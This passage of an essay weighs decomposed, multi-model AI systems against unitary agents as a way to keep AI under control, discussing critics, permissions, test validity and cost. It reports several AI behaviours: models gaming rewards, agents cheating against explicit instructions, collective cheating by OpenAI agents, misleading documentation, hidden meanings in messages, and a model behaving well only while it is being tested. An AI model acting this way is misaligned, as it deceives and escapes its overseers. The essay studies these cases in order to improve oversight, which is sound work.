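In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a further argument for building on language models. They discussed language agents, in which a program repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Anybody could open the file for one agent, Sam Moore, and read that Sam's goal was to run in a local election. Sam spent the day asking the other residents for their votes.

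Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents avoid a common problem with training. Researchers once trained an AI system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. People can give a language agent the instruction in English, and the model's common sense rules out flipping the brick. If an agent plans to seize power, people can find the plan in its files and switch the agent off.

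They illustrate the benefit with estimates by Carlsmith, who set out the risk that humanity permanently loses control of general AI in six propositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask how large the risk is if general AI is built, so they use only the last four:

| | Safe systems much harder to build | Some systems seek power | They disempower humanity | This is an existential catastrophe | Product |
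|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 9.9% |
| With language agents, large effect | 0.04 | 0.325 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05% |
| With language agents, modest effect | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrations, not measurements. They all depend on people being able to read and set an agent's real goals, so if people can't do this, the first three numbers rise together.

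Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the underlying model might have goals of its own and gave three reasons not to worry much. The model has no information that its answers drive an agent, its weights stay fixed during use, and people could read any long-term plan it stored in the agent's memory.

Fixed weights remain common, but the other two reasons look weaker now. Developers today train models to work as agents and tell them which tools they have, so a model can usually predict fairly well what its answers will do. Much of this training rewards models for passing automatic checks, which brings back the problem of the red brick. A model now has habits learned from those rewards as well as its written goal. In Vaid's experiments, the instructions forbade cheating in plain English, but most agents that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated.

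Readable files are also less informative than they seemed. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the documentation described minimising misinformation while the code promoted it. Drexler agreed in 2023 that messages in human language may carry meanings that people can't see. He takes the safer position that it matters more for people to be able to read a proposal than an agent's thoughts, and he would even accept unreadable messages among the models that develop the proposal.

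### Whether weak models can teach anything about strong ones

A structure may pass every test because no component was able or inclined to attack it. Suppose the hospital runs its system for six months without a problem, but its planner was too weak to notice that the managers never read past page ten. Those six months provide no evidence about how the system would do with a planner that would notice. This is probably the best objection to early work, since a control technique is meant to hold against a model that looks for weaknesses in it.

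Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a misaligned planner by telling a model to play the attacker, which shows them at least what an attacker of that ability can do. A structure that fails such a test is unsafe with stronger models too, unless someone fixes it. Early experiments are much better at finding bad designs than at certifying good ones, because a pass only shows that the structure survived the attacks this model tried.

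The objection is also less convincing now because current models sometimes behave strategically. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test, for example, organised their cheating without being told to. Waiting for stronger models also has a drawback, because they may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Testing a model too weak to recognise the test may give more accurate results, although about a less dangerous attacker.

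### Systems too weak to matter

Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep some fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but asks what anyone would then do with them. If systems weak enough to keep from cooperating can't do anything decisive, they won't stop somebody else's stronger system from destroying the world six months later. On this view, research on decomposed systems could succeed completely without changing that outcome.

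Drexler replied that such systems could be extremely good at bounded jobs like engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks on defences. People could use them to build defences before the stronger systems arrive. The defenders would move first, could gather very large physical resources, and could restrict what later attackers can get. Yudkowsky had spoken of flipping the table, and Drexler described his plan as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Strong systems could then make any plan, but it would have limited effect.

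Drexler's reply is coherent, but it depends heavily on timing. Another participant in the discussion agreed that such systems could do enough, but doubted that careful researchers would find them before less careful ones built a more integrated system. Physical defences also require factories, materials and political agreement, none of which improves as quickly as software. Drexler recently answered the political problem by arguing that analysts can prepare plans that their leaders need not endorse until a crisis changes their minds. That is a good reason to prepare early, but the crisis might not leave enough time to build anything.

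Software defences are more promising, because engineers can install them quickly. AI companies could also use decomposed systems in their own research. If separate components propose, check and approve changes to the next model's training data, a misaligned agent will find it harder to tamper with that model. Fairly weak systems would then affect stronger ones directly, without anybody having to defend the whole world first. Weakness alone therefore doesn't make a system useless, although this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection if a competitor skips the precautions.

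### How fast a test ages

METR measures AI ability by time horizon. The 50% horizon, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. As an example, take a planner with a horizon of 27 hours. If the trend held for 14.4 months, the horizon of the newest planners would double four times:

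27 × 2^(14.4 ÷ 3.6) = 27 × 2⁴ = 432 hours

That is nearly eleven working weeks. Over a year the horizon would grow tenfold. If a team tested its critics against a 27-hour planner and took a year to publish, its paper would describe a planner far weaker than those its readers were using. In Yudkowsky's six months, the horizon would more than triple, to about 86 hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The true value of a horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

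A doubling also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a 432-hour planner wouldn't necessarily be sixteen times as hard to check.

Progress could also speed up. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

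However, the horizons look far shorter on messy real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, one extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A test built from real hospital work might therefore stay useful for longer than one built from tidy programming problems. Models that are reliable only on short jobs also suit a decomposed system fairly well, because it mostly gives them short jobs.

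Tests can also become too easy to tell strong models apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes this happening to METR's earlier tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But too few tasks were still hard enough to measure Opus 4.6 precisely, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A set of planted faults would likewise stop telling critics apart once every critic found nearly all of them.

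### What should carry over to stronger models

If the hospital replaces its planner with a much stronger one, the interfaces and permissions can stay the same. A plan still has to reach the critics as a complete document and the acting agents as separate steps. If the software that controls deletion compares both databases itself, a more capable agent still can't delete a record by giving a false report about the copy. A stronger model may find an unnoticed bug in that software, but fixing it also protects against later models.

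The records should keep much of their value when the models change. The logs show which plans the managers approved, what went wrong and who noticed, so the hospital can run the new planner on the old cases and compare the results. The managers can also reuse the methods of measuring dependence between critics, by giving any new group the same 300 faulty plans. They can't assume the result will be the same, because Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and nine newer ones might be worth more or fewer.

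Detection rates are the least likely to last. Nobody knows how quickly they fall as planners improve, but suppose a set of critics misses 5% of harmful plans today, and that this share doubles each time the planner's horizon doubles. After four doublings, or 14.4 months, the same critics would miss 80%. Better critics would offset some or perhaps all of this increase, but the managers could find out how much only by testing again. Anyone who publishes a detection rate should therefore state which planner and critics were tested, and when.

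Remedies that depend on how models respond, such as the safety lead, are harder to classify. They helped several generations of Claude models, which is encouraging, but one of those models still fell short on one task. The hospital should retest these remedies whenever it changes a model, as it should with detection rates.

Even permissions will last only if people don't change them. A planner that can do eleven weeks' work will get bigger jobs than one that can do three days' work, and its users will have commercial reasons to give it wider access. The managers would then be running a new system, even if its name stayed the same. They should have the new planner write new attacks to test the system, because the faults planted by the old planner may be too easy to catch to make a useful test.

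## What decomposition costs, and whether developers will pay

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a single agent that would plan the migration, carry it out and report on its own work, for less money and in half the time. If the managers accept, many of the control techniques in earlier sections will not apply. Drexler expects such offers to be worse than they look, at least for large projects, but several of his critics expect them to outcompete systems built from several models.

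### Whether anybody needs a unitary agent

In 2019 Drexler argued that unitary agents offer no compelling value, because a collection of services could do the same work and give people more ways to keep it safe. In 2023 he added that merging planning, strategic decisions, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would be costly on a large project, and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. He also conceded that year that language models had weakened his 2019 report's argument that a single system with every ability would be too complicated. Drexler was judging what is worth building, and he thought people would probably develop general agents anyway.

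Drexler's January 2026 claim that systems with several components have become dominant is about what people build. The evidence for it in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is thin. The paper quotes a Berkeley research group, which wrote in February 2024 that such systems increasingly achieve the best results, and otherwise refers to his own essays. One of these, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, lists many companies' products in a footnote, but adds that an AI model wrote the list, nobody checked it, and readers should not cite it as fact.

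The claim could be true and still mean little, because the term "compound system" can be defined very broadly. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define it as at least one AI model plus other components that change the data in ways the model did not learn. Under this definition, a chatbot with a template that rewrites the user's question is a compound system, even though it has none of the open agency's safeguards.

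Commenters on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Comprehensive AI Services) were already arguing about this in 2023. One said that the field had moved away from Drexler's modular world, since three big companies had three big models, and all copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and much the same values. Another replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and did not coordinate with its copies. The claim about coordination has held up poorly, now that 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, mostly copies of one model, have organised their own cheating. But general models do fill many separate roles, as Drexler expected.

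### What one agent does better

In a reply to Drexler's 2023 review of his report, one reader expected unitary agents to decide faster than an open agency, which has to pass each proposal through critics and people. In a war or a cyberattack, the side that observes, decides and acts sooner may win, so each side has a reason to automate at least as much as the other. A second reader doubted that armed forces would accept an agent that modifies itself, because they could not be sure it was still the system they had tested. The first answered that self-modification isn't important here and that what matters is having one model hold the full picture and make the decisions, which also keeps the response consistent on different fronts.

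Another reply was that although services can do all the productive work in an economy, somebody who simply wants more money may prefer to a bounded service an agent that earns it by any means it can find, with little supervision. This is a good objection, because Drexler's case for bounded tasks assumes that users have bounded wishes. The hospital wants its records moved by June, which is a bounded wish, but a person with a trading account may want as much money as the agent can make.

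Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the 2019 report with Drexler, described a trade-off in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Soares later posed a similar dilemma, but Ngo said more about why combining services is hard.

His own essay was an example, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing it, and the impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He objected only to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify, or even understand, because he expected training to find better ones. He also thought that merging services would be more efficient if many of them needed the same mental faculties.

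The essay example is less of a problem for the open agency of 2023, in which one large model can understand the whole subject and write the whole plan, and another can read it. Ngo's argument about people seems stronger now than it did then. He wrote that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice. The remaining system might then get an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

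The pressure builds as agents get faster. Suppose the hospital's agents work for an hour on each batch of records, and a manager then takes an hour to approve the next one. If new agents finish a batch in six minutes, the cycle falls from 120 minutes to 66. The agents are ten times as fast, but the migration is only 1.8 times as fast, and the manager's approval takes up 91% of the cycle. Drexler answers that people can guide and monitor the work from outside its fastest loops. For example, the managers could approve the plan once and then inspect a sample of batches, which would save time partly by checking less of the work.

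### The bitter lesson

Ngo's preference for learned connections resembles the argument of *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton described how researchers working on games and speech recognition kept trying to build in the way they thought their own minds worked, but methods that used less human knowledge and far more computation did much better. Schiestle and Imbrie warn against concluding that scale is all a developer needs. Sutton's claim was about "general methods that leverage computation", and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took new training methods as well as more computation.

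If training beats hand-built structure inside a model, it might also beat hand-built structure around one. Drexler answers that this lesson concerns how models learn, not how people apply them. His *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* argues for dividing the work however good the model is, because problems have a structure of their own and people want solutions they can read. Omar Khattab similarly distinguished maximising intelligence from engineering a system in a 2025 talk at AI Engineer's conference.

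But abilities do move from systems into models, and Schiestle and Imbrie give several examples. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network that proposed moves and another that judged positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with a single network and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. It also trained for only 72 hours on one machine, while AlphaGo had trained for months on many.

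Their next example, chain-of-thought prompting, poses a problem for Drexler's answer. It means asking a model to reason step by step, and in 2023 users did this with finished models. Drexler mentioned it as a case of models helping to structure their own work. By the following year, OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason this way without the prompt. Drexler's answer depends on the distinction between training a model and applying it, but a technique can move from application into training, as this one did. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning from users, who therefore lost some of the readability that was Drexler's second reason for dividing work.

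This can happen even to safety measures. Researchers first steered models by adding separately learned adjustments while the models ran, then used the same idea in training to interrupt a model's processing when it headed towards harmful output. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, this "circuit breaker" method was more robust than other prominent safety training and made the model only slightly less helpful. The method makes a model better behaved, but it doesn't give anyone a separate check on it.

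I don't want to overstate the trend, since Schiestle and Imbrie also describe movement in the other direction.

New abilities in models lead developers to build new systems around them, and lessons from those systems then go into the next models. This process can move abilities from the system into the model, but not permissions. A model can learn to check whether it should delete a record, but only something outside the model can block the deletion.

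Coordination may be the next ability to move. If developers train a coordinator together with the agents under it, and reward the team for its results, training will favour whatever roles and messages score best, whether or not people can read the messages. *Orchestrating Intelligence* itself predicts that AI-designed architectures will replace human-designed workflows, and that models will exchange numerical representations instead of text. It also predicts that the specialised components will stay comprehensible, which seems optimistic because joint training doesn't reward components for keeping roles that people can describe.

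Ethan Mollick applies the bitter lesson to human organisations in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*. He describes employees who mapped how their company really worked and found processes whose outputs nobody used. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), Mollick suggests that AI agents might train on outputs alone if an organisation can define quality and supply enough examples. The hospital has few examples, since it rarely moves all its records. Its definition of quality could also miss a copy of the records left on an outside company's computers, which is the kind of harm a readable process helps people find.

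### What teams gain and lose

Whether structure still pays is partly a matter of measurement. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. They gave every arrangement the same tools and the same maximum number of steps, so that a team could not win just by having a bigger budget. These are the best and worst team results, as changes relative to the single agent's score:

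| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough, while a team could search several sources at once. Making a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three actions: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

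The results support the reply about keeping all the information in one place. A single agent can access its whole history, whereas agents in a team have to compress their information into messages, which loses some of it. Splitting a fixed budget also leaves each agent with less, which hurts performance most when a task involves many tools.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. If that holds, stronger models will give developers less reason to use teams. But the rule is rough, since on the office tasks the best kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that already scored 63%. The models tested are also old by now, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so the small differences there could be due to chance.

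Coordination was expensive. Its overhead, compared with a single agent's run, was 58% for agents that worked separately, 263% for agents that debated, 285% for teams with a coordinator and 515% for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages. Kim and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the success rate by the relative amount of work. If the average overhead applied to financial analysis, the team with a coordinator would get

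0.631 ÷ 3.85 ≈ 0.16

compared with 0.349 for the single agent. So even on its best task, the team would achieve less than half as much per unit of work.

The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked them. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The comparison still favours checking the work, but the coordinator that checked it had also divided it up, so the check was not independent.

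Other research supports this. Kim and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which identified 14 ways teams fail, and Gao and colleagues' finding that teams helped less as models improved. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew, because agents repeated one another's work, were too alike, or spent too much effort coordinating. By contrast, Kim and colleagues also cite a method that chooses a suitable arrangement for each question and performs comparably at 6% to 45% of the cost. MAKER's million correct moves also show how much dividing a task can achieve when each step has a definite answer.

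### Dividing work for speed or for checking

None of these measurements quite captures the overhead of an open agency, because the teams divided the work to get more of it done, and no team had an independent critic with the power to block a plan. Performance on a Minecraft task drops when three agents share it, but one agent could do the whole task and a second could inspect the result. The second agent wouldn't need the first one's full history, and the two wouldn't have to exchange messages throughout. Suppose a planner uses 100 units of computation to write a plan and three critics use 20 each to read it. The overhead is 60%, far below the 285% for a team with a coordinator.

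A system can also have many components and no checks. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. We can't tell from these counts whether anything checks the model that directs them. The essay notes that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own.

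Its economic argument for dividing work is also about performance. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size times the amount of training data. The best amount of data grows with size, so the computation grows with the square of size. Training one model with 500 billion parameters would take as much computation as training (500 ÷ 50)² = 100 models with 50 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have ten times as many parameters, and each would be cheaper to run. Drexler admits that this leaves out the expertise needed to train specialists and the work of coordinating them, though he expects AI to reduce both. Even if he is right, this argument only gives developers a reason to train many specialists, not to let any of them veto another.

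The two aims often lead to different choices:

| Design choice | For performance | For checking |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Whichever is best or cheapest, often copies | Different models, so that they make different mistakes |
| Messages | As rich as possible, readable or not | Few, and in a form people can inspect |
| Critics | Only where they raise the score | On every consequential plan, with power to block it |
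| People | Only where they improve the result | Wherever a mistake would be irreversible |

Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy did better than a single agent on business and worse on ethics, a result that the conditions in the middle column can produce.

### Who would pay

How much the extra computation matters depends on its share of the total cost. Suppose a single agent's computation for the hospital's migration costs $20,000. Even the largest overhead in Kim and colleagues' study, 515%, would add only $103,000, or about 5% of the $2 million budget, and one leak of patient records could easily cost more. But suppose a company charges customers 1 cent per answer and spends half a cent of that on computation. An overhead of 285% would raise its computation cost to about 1.9 cents per answer, so it would lose money on each one.

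Developers will probably accept some safeguards much more readily than others. Narrow permissions and a program that compares two databases before deleting anything use almost no computation, and they also prevent ordinary accidents. Critics cost more to run, but a company will pay for them if they catch faults that its customers would notice. Human approval is the hardest safeguard to persuade developers to adopt, because waiting for it takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. It is also hard to persuade them to adopt a critic that looks only for deliberate sabotage, since it may find nothing for years.

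The hospital has good reasons to pay for such safeguards anyway, because it would be held responsible for a leak. A developer whose agent might harm people who are not its customers has much weaker reasons, unless insurers or the law give it stronger ones. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that making catastrophic goals unachievable may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on global coordination, and expected unified agents, once somebody built them, to overtake collections of services. Cheaper critics would not remove that disagreement, because a developer that wants an agent to make as much money as it can may not want a critic, however little it costs.
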